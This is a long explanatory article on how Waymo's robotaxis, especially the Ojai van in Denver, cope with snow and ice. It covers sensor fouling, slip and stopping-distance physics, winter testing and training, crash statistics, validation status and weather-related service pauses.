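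The comparison suggests that the number of sensors matters less in winter than how well they work and how clean they stay. It does not show how much better the Ojai is, because Waymo has not published a test of both vehicles in the same snow.

### Hail, heavy ice and missing measurements

Denver also gets large hail. Morteza Lahijanian, who teaches aerospace engineering at the University of Colorado Boulder, was excited that Waymo was coming but wondered how the roof sensors would withstand hail. Waymo's statement about its fifth-generation service is only a partial answer, because the company did not say how big the hailstones were or whether they had damaged anything, and the Ojai's roof carries different equipment. A cracked sensor cover would be a more lasting problem than a snowy one, because heaters and wipers can't repair it.

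Outsiders worry more about heavy icing. Zhu told Westword that snow, ice and slush can stick to the sensor housings and "blind or degrade performance". Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* repeated her warning in March 2026, when the Ojai was already driving around downtown Denver. The article also listed improvements to the cleaning systems, radar and lidar, but that information came from Waymo.

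No independent laboratory appears to have published measurements of the Ojai's sensors in snow. The research described above mostly used lidars from companies such as Luminar, Ouster and Velodyne. Waymo designs its own lidar, so the studies can suggest what kinds of problems the Ojai faces in snow, but not how severe they are.

Researchers know how to run such tests. *Assessing the effects of severe winter weather on automotive lidar* (2023) draws on more than 40 terabytes of data that seven lidars collected over three winters in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. A comparable study of the Ojai could measure how much range each sensor loses as snow gets heavier and how long its cover stays clear in freezing rain. The researchers would need raw sensor data that only Waymo can provide.

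In March 2026 Waymo released videos of its vehicles driving through snow in Denver and five other cities. The videos show that the cars could manage those stretches of road, but not how often ice blocked a sensor or a specialist had to step in. Denver had also just had its warmest and driest winter in nearly a century, so the Ojai had driven in little snow there. When the service opened to the public in September, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

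## How the software handles snow-covered and slippery roads

Even with clear sensors, the software has to work out how slippery the road is and drive accordingly. According to a short passage in Waymo's October 2025 post on winter driving, which gives no numbers, the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. It combines this information with what the car "feels" and how other road users behave, then adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. Engineers know a good deal about each of these steps from ordinary cars, but Waymo may do some of them differently.

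### Recognizing the surface

Waymo's post includes photos of icy streets, well-plowed roads, tire tracks through snow, light dustings and slush. Hawkins reports that Waymo's models also distinguish wet snow from powder. A single block can have several of these surfaces, such as bare wheel tracks with slush between them and ice near the stop line, where braking tires have polished the snow.

Waymo has not said which clues the software uses to tell road surfaces apart. Snow is bright and rough, so cameras can usually distinguish it from asphalt. Smooth ice and standing water reflect most of a laser pulse away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the lidar data. The gap doesn't show whether the surface is water or ice, but the air temperature helps indicate which is more likely.

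Black ice, a thin, clear film that lets the asphalt show through, is the hardest case. Frances Zhu, the Colorado School of Mines professor, told Westword that it is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors." Waymo's Robert Chen told Hawkins that its system could already handle black ice, and mentioned freezing weather in Austin the winter before. Both could be right, because a car may recover well from a slide on ice that its sensors didn't detect.

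### Measuring grip through the wheels

Waymo does not explain what it means by "feels," but ordinary cars already measure how fast each wheel turns. Comparing that with the speed of the car gives the slip, s. During braking:

s = (v − ωr) / v

Here v is the car's speed, ω is the wheel's rotation speed and r is the tire's radius. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked wheel. If the car is moving at 20 mph and the wheel is turning at a rate that matches 16 mph, the slip is 0.2, or 20%. Normal braking on dry asphalt produces a slip of a few percent, but light braking on ice can produce far more.

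Anti-lock brakes ease off when a wheel's slip climbs too high. Electronic stability control compares the car's motion with the steering direction and brakes individual wheels to straighten the car. In MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, Raj Rajamani, an autonomous vehicle expert at the University of Minnesota, noted that federal rules require stability control on all new cars. He assumed Waymo's cars had something similar.

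These measurements reveal little when a car is rolling along a flat street at a steady speed. It needs very little grip then, so its wheels slip about as little on ice as on asphalt. The software can detect how slippery the road is only when the car brakes, speeds up or turns, and by then the car may need the grip. Some human drivers tap the brakes on an empty stretch to test the road. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars do this.

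Zhu told Westword that people slow down before a bridge or a shaded stretch because they expect ice there, whereas self-driving cars lack that intuition and may respond only after they start to slip. Programmers could build in some of that intuition, since bridges are on the map and the software can calculate where shadows will fall. Waymo has not described such a feature, but it says the software infers surface conditions from other road users, so a van sliding at the next intersection could serve as a warning.

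### Passing a slippery spot to other cars

When a Waymo car hits a slippery patch, it also sends the location to the rest of the fleet, Chen told Hawkins. Waymo's October 2025 post describes each vehicle as a "mobile weather station" that shares its data with the other cars in the same city.

Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) explains how the company mapped fog. The software used data from the cars' sensors, including signs of raindrops on the sensor windows, to classify the weather and estimate its intensity. Engineers combined this information with data from visibility instruments to measure visibility numerically. They then used readings from many cars to map fog as it moved into San Francisco from the Pacific and burned off later in the morning. The cars also detected drizzle that wet the roads but did not appear on the National Weather Service's local radar.

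Waymo built the map because official weather stations are often at airports, where conditions can be quite different from those a few miles away. Curtis Walker, the transportation weather researcher in Boulder, said in The Denver Gazette that Denver's airport is far out on the plains, so its weather station is a poor guide to conditions downtown. He said cars could report the weather street by street.

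The 2022 post mentions that wet and icy roads can be slippery, but it only describes maps of fog and rain. Public evidence that Waymo shares the locations of slippery spots among its cars is therefore limited to Chen's remark and the general sentence in the 2025 post. Spokesperson Sandy Karp also told Westword in March 2026 that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet," but she may have meant either live warnings or the use of recordings from one car to improve the software in all of them.

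Ice is harder to map than fog. Several cars are likely to measure a fog bank because it can cover a whole neighborhood, but an icy patch may be only a few meters long, and a salt truck can remove it. Waymo has not said how precisely its cars mark an icy patch, how long a warning lasts, or whether other cars respond by slowing down or taking another street.

A car also has to find the patch before the system can warn others. In August 2026 Waymo had a "couple dozen" vehicles in Denver, according to The Colorado Sun, in an area of about 50 square miles, or roughly one car for every two square miles. Hours could pass without a Waymo driving down a quiet side street, and the first to arrive would get no warning. Sharing should work better as the fleet grows, and Waymo plans to have hundreds of Ojais in Colorado.

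Snow in Denver often melts during the day and refreezes at night, as The Denver Gazette pointed out. A car that crosses an intersection at 4 p.m. may report only wet pavement, but by 9 p.m. the water may have frozen. The earlier report would then be misleading unless the software also accounted for the falling temperature.

### Finding the lane under snow

Snow also hides lane markings, so the camera-based lane-keeping systems in many cars don't work. Rajamani told MPR News that Waymo's cars can use lidar and a digital map to find their position instead.

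When snow hides the lane from all of the car's sensors, the general method for staying in it is to measure the distance to objects that snow doesn't move, such as buildings and poles, and compare the result with the map. If the map shows a lamppost 4 meters to the right of the lane's center and the lidar measures 4.5 meters, the car is half a meter too far left. The software compares many objects at once, because someone may have replaced a lamppost or a snowdrift may have changed its outline.

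Snow is difficult for the software because people may no longer be driving in the lanes shown on the map. "The roads completely change when there's snow," Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said at a public event in September 2025, according to Westword. She said the system needed more experience with such conditions.

If a plow leaves a snowbank 1.5 meters wide along a street with two 3.3-meter lanes in the same direction, only 5.1 meters remain, and drivers may form a single line down the middle. A robotaxi that kept to the center of its mapped lane would either run into the bank or squeeze in beside the line of cars. It has to follow the traffic instead, and Zhu says self-driving cars rely on surrounding vehicles as well as maps when snow covers the road. Tire tracks can also help, but they may cross the buried lane markings or lead into a driveway.

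Zhu also told Westword that self-driving cars struggle with patchy plowing because they have trouble detecting subtle cues such as the edges of curbs and snowbanks. Waymo, however, said in March that its cars could already identify snowbanks and drive around them, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). The company was still working on where to stop for passengers. Karp said that riders who find a snowbank outside the door when they arrive can tap a "pull ahead" button in the app or ask support staff to move the car a little farther. Waymo was also studying how each city plows and closes its streets.

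Snow can also cover road signs. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Hawkins that a person can recognize a stop sign when only a third of it is visible, but software may not if its training didn't include partly covered signs. Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder also wondered how Waymo's cars would read signs in a snow-covered city.

Waymo's map includes the locations of stop signs, so a car should be able to stop at a mapped sign even if snow covers it completely. The risk of missing a sign is greater for those put up since the last map update, such as signs around construction sites. Snow can also cover a traffic light. The map shows where the light is but not whether it is red, so the software has to infer that from other traffic or treat the light as broken.

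### How much longer it takes to stop

Once the software has an estimate of the grip, it has to choose a speed. The friction coefficient, μ, is the greatest force the tires can exert along the road divided by the weight pressing them onto it. A car of mass m traveling at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². On a level road, brakes that use all the available grip produce a force of μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car stops after a distance d, when this force has used up all the energy:

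½mv² = μmgd

d = v² / (2μg)

The mass cancels out, so in this simple model a van with four passengers needs the same distance as an empty one. The speed matters a great deal, because doubling it makes the distance four times as long. At 30 mph, or 13.4 meters per second, the formula gives:

| Surface | μ | Distance to stop from 30 mph | Same, on a 5% downhill slope | Speed from which the car can stop in 13 m on the level |
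|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 13 m | 14 m | 30 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 46 m | 61 m | 16 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 m | 183 m | 11 mph |

The friction coefficients are round numbers chosen to illustrate the calculation. They are not measurements of the Ojai, and Waymo has not published any. Real values vary a lot, and ice just below freezing, for example, is usually slipperier than very cold ice.

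On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, so for gentle slopes μ in the formula becomes μ − s, where s is the steepness. A 5% slope, which drops 5 meters every 100 meters, halves the effective grip on ice but hardly changes it on dry asphalt. On a 10% slope with μ at 0.1, the car would not stop.

The calculation also leaves out reaction time. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 meters every second before the brakes take hold. If a robotaxi took half a second to react and a human took one and a half, the robotaxi would need about 20 meters to stop on dry asphalt and the human about 33. On ice, they would need roughly 98 and 112 meters. The robotaxi's stopping distance would be 40% shorter than the human's on dry asphalt but only 12% shorter on ice, where the car slides for most of the distance. Both reaction times are assumptions, since Waymo gives no figure in its winter post.

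Better software can detect a hazard sooner and choose a lower speed, but it can't increase the tires' grip on the road. Waymo (2019) acknowledged this limit, writing that a vehicle's capabilities restrict both self-driving cars and human drivers, and that in some conditions nobody should drive.

Slippery roads affect gentle driving as well as emergencies. A comfortable stop at a red light takes a deceleration of about 2 meters per second squared, which is the most that packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 can provide. A robotaxi that started braking at its usual point would have no grip to spare, so it needs to brake earlier and more gently.

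Turning also uses grip, which limits a car's speed through a bend of radius r to √(μgr). For a radius of 15 meters, about that of a turn at a city intersection, the limit is 23 mph on dry asphalt, 12 mph on packed snow and 9 mph on ice. Braking in the bend uses some of the grip available for turning, so the car should do most of its braking beforehand.

All of this depends on recognizing the surface correctly. If the software mistook ice for dry asphalt and started braking 13 meters before a stop line, the car would cross the line at about 28 mph. A small patch of ice does much less harm. If only 5 of those 13 meters were ice and the rest were dry, the car would overshoot the line by about 4 meters, which could still put it in the crosswalk.

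### Tires and driven wheels

The Ojai has rear-wheel drive. Waymo does not emphasize this, but Zeekr disclosed it in a February 2026 letter to federal regulators explaining the van's identification numbers. The letter, *Vehicle Identification Number Deciphering Information for RT vehicles* (Block, 2026), uses the van's old name and lists only one drive system for the 2026 model year, a 200-kilowatt electric motor system that drives the rear wheels.

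The Ojai cannot send power to its front wheels, which weakens one argument for using it in snow. Kothari, a writer at the electric-car site InsideEVs, suggested in September 2026 that the van would benefit from being electric, because electric cars can shift power between wheels within a split second of detecting slip. Electric cars that drive all four wheels do have this advantage. The Ojai's motor can still cut power very quickly when the rear wheels spin, and braking one spinning wheel can direct more of the force to the other.

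Rear-wheel drive matters most when the van sets off or climbs. If half the van's weight rests on the rear wheels, they can push it up a slope of about 10% on packed snow or 5% on ice. With four-wheel drive, it could climb slopes about twice as steep. Waymo's Denver service does not reach the mountains, where rear-wheel drive would cause the most trouble.

The brakes act on all four wheels, so the stopping distances in the table would be the same with four-wheel drive. Like other electric cars, the Ojai also slows down by using its motor as a generator, which is called regenerative braking. This acts only on the rear wheels, so too much of it on ice could make the back of the van slide out. Electric cars generally reduce regenerative braking when they detect slip and rely on the ordinary brakes.

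Tires could make a bigger difference than which wheels are driven. Winter tires have rubber that stays soft in the cold and tread with many small cuts that grip snow. If they raised the friction coefficient μ on packed snow from 0.2 to 0.3, the van would stop from 30 mph in 31 meters instead of 46. Waymo does not appear to have said, in its winter post or elsewhere, which tires the Ojai uses or whether it changes them for winter.

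### Do cautious cars get in the way?

A car that slows to 11 mph on ice may be right to do so but still annoy the drivers behind it. Zhu told Westword that Waymo tends to be cautious, so Denver may have more robotaxis stopped at the side of the road. She warned that a lot of "timid drivers" could also cause problems.

In November 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo temporarily stopped the service. An unplowed street could leave a robotaxi stuck in much the same way.

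Slow driving can also be dangerous if the drivers behind don't expect it. If a robotaxi is doing 11 mph on ice and a car approaches from behind at 25 mph, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the second driver has to start braking at least 20 meters away to avoid a collision, or about 29 meters away with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Westword reported that two fatal collisions had involved Waymo cars by October 2025. In both, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in standstill traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot. Waymo's cars were not considered at fault.

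The best argument for Waymo's caution is that a human driving 25 mph on ice is going too fast, since a car at that speed needs about 64 meters to stop, even with instant reactions. Waymo also says that its cars respond to low grip consistently, which should make them easier for other drivers to predict. Caution seems to have helped in warmer cities. A July 2026 report by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by the Colorado Sun, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

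This reply holds for a robotaxi that slows down on real ice, but not for one that drives slowly on wet asphalt because the software misclassifies it as ice, or one that stops in a traffic lane. Waymo sets its own limits on slow driving and stranded cars, but it has not said whether it relaxes them when it snows.

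## How Waymo trained and tested for winter

Waymo's Robert Chen told Hawkins in October 2025 that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent. To make up for this, Waymo sends cars to snowy places, lets them lose traction on closed courses, and simulates rare storms.

### Why the shortage matters

Waymo's mileage figures suggest the share is far below 5%. In its post on winter driving that month, the company wrote that it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow over the years. It reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving, and 50,000 miles would be 0.05% of 100 million. By spring 2026, the driverless fleet was covering about 50,000 miles every two hours, based on the totals Waymo published for March and June.

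The software learns from examples, and it has even fewer examples of rare events happening together than of each one alone. If one recording in 20 contains snow and one in 1,000 shows a child running into the road, only about one in 20,000 will show both.

A shortage of snowy test recordings can also hide mistakes. Suppose the software detects 99.9% of pedestrians in clear weather and 95% in snow, and snow makes up 1% of the test recordings. Its overall score would be 99.85%, even though it misses pedestrians 50 times as often in snow as in clear weather. Engineers can avoid this by scoring snow separately, but they need enough snowy recordings to do so. Chen said Waymo was using AI to augment and analyze the data it had.

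A year later, Hughes (2026) reported in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* that experts considered the problems of snow solvable but thought Waymo would still need more training data and time.

### Road trips

Waymo began testing in cold weather in 2012, when it was still a Google project. That year it drove modified Lexus cars on public roads around Lake Tahoe, in the Sierra Nevada, according to Fortune (2017). It went back in March 2017 with Chrysler Pacifica minivans to collect snow data for training the software.

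That October, Michigan became the sixth state where Waymo tested its cars, and the company chose it for its snow, sleet and ice, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Waymo Plans to Test Self-Driving Cars in Snowy Conditions* (2017). Waymo already had an engineering center in Novi, near Detroit. In *Michigan is Waymo's winter wonderland*, Waymo wrote that it wanted to test its sensors in wet, cold weather and teach the cars to handle skids on icy, unplowed roads.

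Engineers later drove in the heavier snow of Michigan's Upper Peninsula and in upstate New York. In the winter of 2024–25, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, Waymo tested in both states and in Truckee, a California town nearly 6,000 feet up in the Sierra Nevada.

Road trips are the most realistic of the three methods. The snow has salt and dirt in it, plows leave uneven banks, and other drivers form their own lanes. But a crew that travels 500 miles for a blizzard may find only drizzle. The specialist on board can also hide the software's mistakes.

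The snow miles also come from several generations of hardware. The Pacificas in Michigan had the fourth-generation Waymo Driver, two generations older than the Ojai's. Waymo can still use their recordings to train the software on how people drive on snowy roads, but the recordings are less useful for predicting what the Ojai's sensors will detect.

Jake Tretter, a Waymo technical program manager in Novi, said in *Q&A* (Schwab, 2025) that the company had tested its sixth-generation system in snow the previous winter and had "a ton of data". He also confirmed that the sensors have "a kind of washer fluid" for grime and salt. Waymo has not said how many of its snow miles it drove with the new sensors.

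### Closed courses

Waymo says it uses closed courses to teach its system to recognize and respond to extreme situations, such as losing traction on ice. Engineers can let a car slide there because nobody is in its path, while a specialist on a public street has to prevent a slide if possible.

Engineers can also repeat a test. They can drive the same van over the same ice at 10, 15 and 20 mph, then change only the tires or the software and do it again. This is rarely possible on a public road, because the next car or an hour of sunshine changes the surface.

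Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo needs to learn how a car responds to its controls in different kinds of snow. A closed course is well suited to learning this.

A test course is less suited to surprises, because engineers have to think of a situation before they can stage it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told the same site that safety is all about "the things you didn't think were going to happen". Engineers can set up a sheet of ice and a dummy pedestrian, but they might not think to include someone walking in the road because snow has buried the sidewalk.

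Tretter said Waymo does "a ton of closed-course testing", but neither he nor the company's winter post gave any results. Stopping distances on packed snow and ice would be especially useful, and Waymo could publish them without revealing much about its software.

### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers work on driving in snow at any time of year, including in rare storms. Waymo's example is the New Orleans snowfall in the winter of 2024–25, which it called a once-in-100-year event. The company built a simulated Bourbon Street covered in snow and had its software drive down it. Waymo could hardly have planned a road trip for that storm and may never get another chance to record one like it.

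Engineers can also take one real encounter with a sliding car and rerun it in simulation with heavier snow, worse grip or a cyclist in the next lane. According to Hawkins, Waymo is adding generative AI to its simulations and feeds what its models learn about different kinds of snow back into training.

The results depend on how closely the simulated snow resembles real snow. Suppose the simulator gives ice a friction coefficient of 0.15 when the real value is 0.1. A simulated car going 20 mph would need 27 meters to stop. If the real car started braking 27 meters before a crosswalk, it would reach it at about 11.5 mph.

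The same applies to the sensors. If simulated flakes scatter laser light too neatly, the software may learn to filter them perfectly but filter real ones poorly. Engineers can check for this only by comparing the simulation with real recordings, so a shortage of recordings made in snow also makes the simulation harder to trust.

Waymo says it has driven billions of miles in simulation, but it has not said how many were in snow or how well the results matched its road tests.

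### The winter of 2025–26

Waymo had more cars in snowy cities that winter than before. Chen had told Hawkins it would be "a really important season for us". The company was already in Denver, Philadelphia, New York and Washington, and it announced its arrival in Detroit on 3 November 2025 and in Minneapolis on 20 November.

In the videos that Waymo released in March 2026, conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit than in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia clip showed a car driving along Market Street, which had just been plowed and had a light dusting of snow, according to PhillyVoice. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov also posted the footage, and 6abc's *Waymo self-driving cars put to the test during recent snow storms* (2026) reported him as saying that the tests were meant to train the cars to respond to snow.

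Waymo chose the clips, so they are weak evidence of how the cars usually perform. The company does not appear to have published how many miles it drove in each kind of snow, or updated its October figure of "tens of thousands of miles".

It did describe some practical lessons. Cold weather affects batteries, so Waymo was adjusting when and how it charges the cars. It was also learning how each city changes its public transit after a storm. These details matter to a taxi service. A van waiting for a charger, for example, can't carry passengers, however well it drives on snow.

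It is also unclear how much of the winter driving the software did itself. In Philadelphia, the software had been driving with a specialist on board since December. In Minneapolis, Waymo only started in late November. If mapping took at least three months there, as it did in Denver, people drove the cars through most of the winter. The sensors would still have recorded plenty of snow for training, but those drives would not have tested the software's braking and steering.

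### Denver's dry winter

Denver should have been a good place to practice driving in snow. Its long-term average is about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service. The 30-year normal at Denver's airport is lower, at 47 inches.

Waymo's first winter in Denver was the warmest and driest in nearly a century, so it brought little winter weather. When Westword reported this in early March 2026, the season was not quite over, since March and April are often snowy in Denver. But the complaint lasted into summer. In July, *Reader* (Mitchell, 2026), a roundup of Westword readers' comments, carried the headline "Waymo didn't get a real winter to test drive".

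Waymo also had few cars in Denver to test in the snow that did fall. Westword counted a dozen, all with employees in the driver's seat. It described the Ojai as a newcomer in March, months after the Jaguars arrived, although Waymo had said in September that it would bring both. If Westword was right, the Ojai, the van that now carries Denver's passengers, drove there for even less of that winter than the Jaguars did.

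Before the service opened, outsiders called for extensive local testing. Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder told The Denver Gazette in September 2025 that Waymo had to do more testing, though he was optimistic and praised its slow approach. Bauchwitz said it was crucial for Waymo to collect "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before carrying paying riders there. Waymo had four seasons in Denver between arriving in September 2025 and opening to the public a year later, but the winter had hardly any snow.

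### Learning from snow elsewhere

Waymo says its cars do not have to learn about snow in Denver, because whatever one vehicle learns benefits all of them. In a statement quoted in Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, the company said its cars had "years of experience navigating snow" and cited lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that same winter.

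This argument holds up well for the basic skills. Ice is slippery for the same reasons in Detroit and Denver, and a snow-covered stop sign looks much the same in both. A human driver who moves from Buffalo to Denver can still use what they learned about winter driving, and the Ojai in Denver runs the same Waymo Driver as the one in Michigan. Tretter said the technology transfers very well to most US cities.

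Some winter driving conditions are local. Denver's snow tends to melt and refreeze, so a sheet of ice may cover the road on a clear morning two days after a storm. A car trained mainly in falling snow in Michigan might have less practice with that. Cities also differ in how they plow and in which streets locals avoid when it snows.

Waymo does not rely entirely on experience from elsewhere. In its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California regulators, the company wrote that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments" but that it still completes "a thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area. Tretter said this is because every city has something unusual, such as the horizontal traffic lights in Austin. If Waymo needs local driving to get used to those, it presumably needs some for snow too.

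The dry winter therefore probably limited Waymo's testing more than its training. The company could train the software for snow with recordings from Detroit, but it had few chances to test it in snow on Denver's streets.

### What the safety record says about snow

Waymo said in its Denver launch post that the Waymo Driver was involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. It based this on about 221 million driverless miles up to March 2026, in which it calculated that its cars had 47 fewer such crashes than average human drivers would have had. In its update for the period up to June, Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes in about 271 million miles.

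The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or about 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

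Neither comparison includes a city with regular snow:

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 (Waymo) | Share of total | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 34% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30% | 35% lower (San Francisco) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 25% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 8% | 4% higher |
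| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 3% | Not included |

The statistics also come mostly from an older vehicle. The latest crashes in the IIHS study date from 2024, according to The Colorado Sun, and Waymo did not announce driverless operation with its sixth-generation system until February 2026. Waymo's own figures extend to June 2026, but the Ojai was still a tiny part of its fleet that spring.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two more limits of the IIHS study. The study left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, because Waymo did not use them at the time. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which can make the injury rate look better because fewer people are inside to get hurt. IIHS President David Harkey said the results showed that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

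Some of Waymo's advantage should carry over to snow. Harkey pointed out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A computer doesn't drink or look at a phone, which is an advantage in winter too. But many winter crashes happen because a sober, attentive driver loses traction or can't see, and Waymo has the least experience with those situations. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the 94% would remain.

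There are too few winter test miles to fill the gap. Waymo's 55 fewer serious crashes were a 95% reduction, so average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, or one every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, a human driver would have a 99% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a serious crash. Even a perfect record over Waymo's snow miles would therefore be almost no evidence of how well it avoids serious crashes in snow.

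The Austin result shows the same problem with less serious crashes. IIHS had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the study's average rate, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result. Waymo has published even fewer miles of driving in snow.

To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious crashes was below one in 4.7 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without one. If 24 cars each drove 150 miles a day in Denver on 30 snowy days, they would cover 108,000 miles in a winter. With 300 cars, the total would be 1.35 million, and 14 million miles would take about ten winters. Minor crashes are much more common, so Waymo could roughly compare those after one winter with the larger fleet. These estimates assume that human drivers crash as often in snow as they do in Phoenix or Los Angeles.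 That is unlikely, so a proper comparison would need the human crash rate on snowy roads in Denver.

It would also need to cover the same days. If Waymo parks its cars during the worst storms while people keep driving, its winter record will make its driving look better than it is.

### Has Waymo validated driverless operation in snow?

Waymo does not appear to have said publicly that it has. Waymo's David Margines told Boston officials that it had not as of July 2025. That October, Hawkins asked Chen when he hoped to do so. Chen answered, "Ha ha, good question," and gave no date.

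Over the following winter, Waymo described the work as unfinished. In its Minneapolis announcement, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was still validating the sixth generation, designed to keep operating in snow and ice. In December, Tretter said northern cities would take longer to open than Miami or Dallas because Waymo needed to validate the cars in snow and ice. In January, Chen told the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, that he looked forward to "validating our system further this winter". In a post about its return to Boston, Waymo said it was validating the system in some of the country's snowiest cities.

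Waymo does not seem to have announced in the spring that it had finished. In November 2026, its page for Toronto still said the company was "building" the sixth generation to operate safely in diverse weather. That month, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) also treated the question as open. Henry Payne, auto columnist for The Detroit News, told the station Michigan's changing weather would help determine how well Waymo's and Tesla's systems work outside warmer climates.

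Waymo's California filing of 14 August 2026, made less than three weeks before the company opened in Denver, gives the most precise account of the operational design domain for the Jaguar and the Ojai. Both cars may drive at any time of day, on all types of road and in all rain and fog, but for now Waymo rules out driverless operation "when there is widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway".

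The filing applies only in California, so it does not show what Waymo has approved for Colorado. Its wording is also older than its date, since Waymo noted that only the map in the description had changed since an application California approved in March 2025. Waymo drives almost none of its California passengers through snow, so it had little reason to request a change. Even so, if Waymo had finished validating the Ojai for snow-covered roads by August, it left an outdated restriction in a formal document about that vehicle.

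The restriction is also narrower than "no driving in snow". It covers widespread accumulation on the road, but Waymo does not define "widespread", and flakes that melt on wet asphalt would not count. Its public position therefore differs by condition:

| Condition | What Waymo has said about driverless operation |
|---|---|
| Rain and fog | Validated, and allowed in the California filing |
| Freezing temperatures | Validated, according to the October 2025 post |
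| Falling snow on a clear road | Not validated in July 2025; not specifically excluded in the California filing |
| Scattered patches of snow or ice | Not specifically excluded in the California filing |
| Widespread snow or ice on the road | Not validated in July 2025; excluded in California in August 2026 |

Waymo has published no such list for Denver. In its launch post, it said it had spent months validating the Waymo Driver's performance "on local streets", but it did not specify the weather. The approval could therefore include snow or be limited to clear streets. In a fact check before the launch, The Colorado Sun confirmed that Waymo was preparing to carry passengers during Denver's winter months. Waymo could do that without driving them on snow, because many winter days in Denver are dry.

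## When Waymo stops driving because of the weather

Whatever weather Waymo has approved for Denver, people or software must still decide on each bad-weather day whether the cars should drive. The software in a car can slow or stop that car, but only people at Waymo can close the service across a whole city.

### Slowing down

The software slows the car when it detects poor grip, so riders arrive later. Nobody at the company has to approve the slowdown.

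The effect on the whole service is larger. If snow turns 20-minute trips into 30-minute ones, the same fleet can carry a third fewer riders an hour. Demand may well rise at the same time. Waymo wrote in its October 2025 post on winter driving that riders need reliable transportation most in winter. Its fares vary with demand, so a snowy evening could bring longer waits and higher prices even if every car keeps moving.

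### When one car stops

If ice covers too many sensors, or the road ahead is outside the car's operational design domain, slowing down is not enough. The car then has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, through what engineers call a minimal risk maneuver. For example, it might steer into a parking lane and turn on its hazard lights. A robotaxi may have nobody inside, so its software must be able to finish the maneuver alone.

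A car in a "minimal risk condition" may still be stopped somewhere unsafe. A space at the curb is better than a traffic lane, which is better than a railroad crossing, but a car that has just lost most of its sensor data may not be able to reach a better place. Driving another 200 meters to find one has its own risks.

Waymo has compared its cars to a motorcyclist who shelters under an overpass in bad weather, according to The Next Web. The comparison fits a robotaxi that finds a space at the side of the road, but not the cars that stopped for fog in San Francisco in 2023 and blocked traffic. Snow makes it harder to stop safely, because plows pile it along the curb, where a robotaxi would normally pull over, and drivers behind need more room to stop.

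If Waymo's remote staff can't help a stopped van continue, a local crew has to come and drive it away. The crew's driver has the same tires and rear-wheel drive to work with, so on an icy hill the van may need a tow truck. The Colorado Sun reported that Waymo needed tow trucks for the cars whose batteries died in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend.

A passenger waiting in a stopped van also depends on the battery for heat. A heater that draws 4 kilowatts uses 40 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, so a well-charged van could keep a passenger warm for much longer than a rescue should take. A van that stopped near the end of its shift might not have enough charge left to do that.

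Sending a crew works well for one car, but a snowstorm can stop many cars at once, and the crews have to drive through the same snow to reach them. If 24 vans stopped across Denver and four crews (a made-up number) each needed 45 minutes per van, the last van would wait four and a half hours. Delays like that are a reason the company might prefer to suspend service before a storm arrives.

### Closing a whole city

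Waymo wrote in the October 2025 post that it expands its service "with clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". The post did not include the guidelines, so a rider in Denver can't look up how many inches of snow would suspend the service.

Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for dangerous conditions, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. The Weather Service issues a watch when dangerous weather is possible and a warning when it is happening or about to happen. Waymo's cars also report the weather on the streets. During a storm in November 2026, Waymo staff were in touch with city emergency departments about when service could safely resume, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods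 Streets* (2026).

Riders learn of a closure from the app and have to travel another way. Waymo told them that day, "We've paused for now due to weather." It did not say in the quoted notice what would happen to people already in a car.

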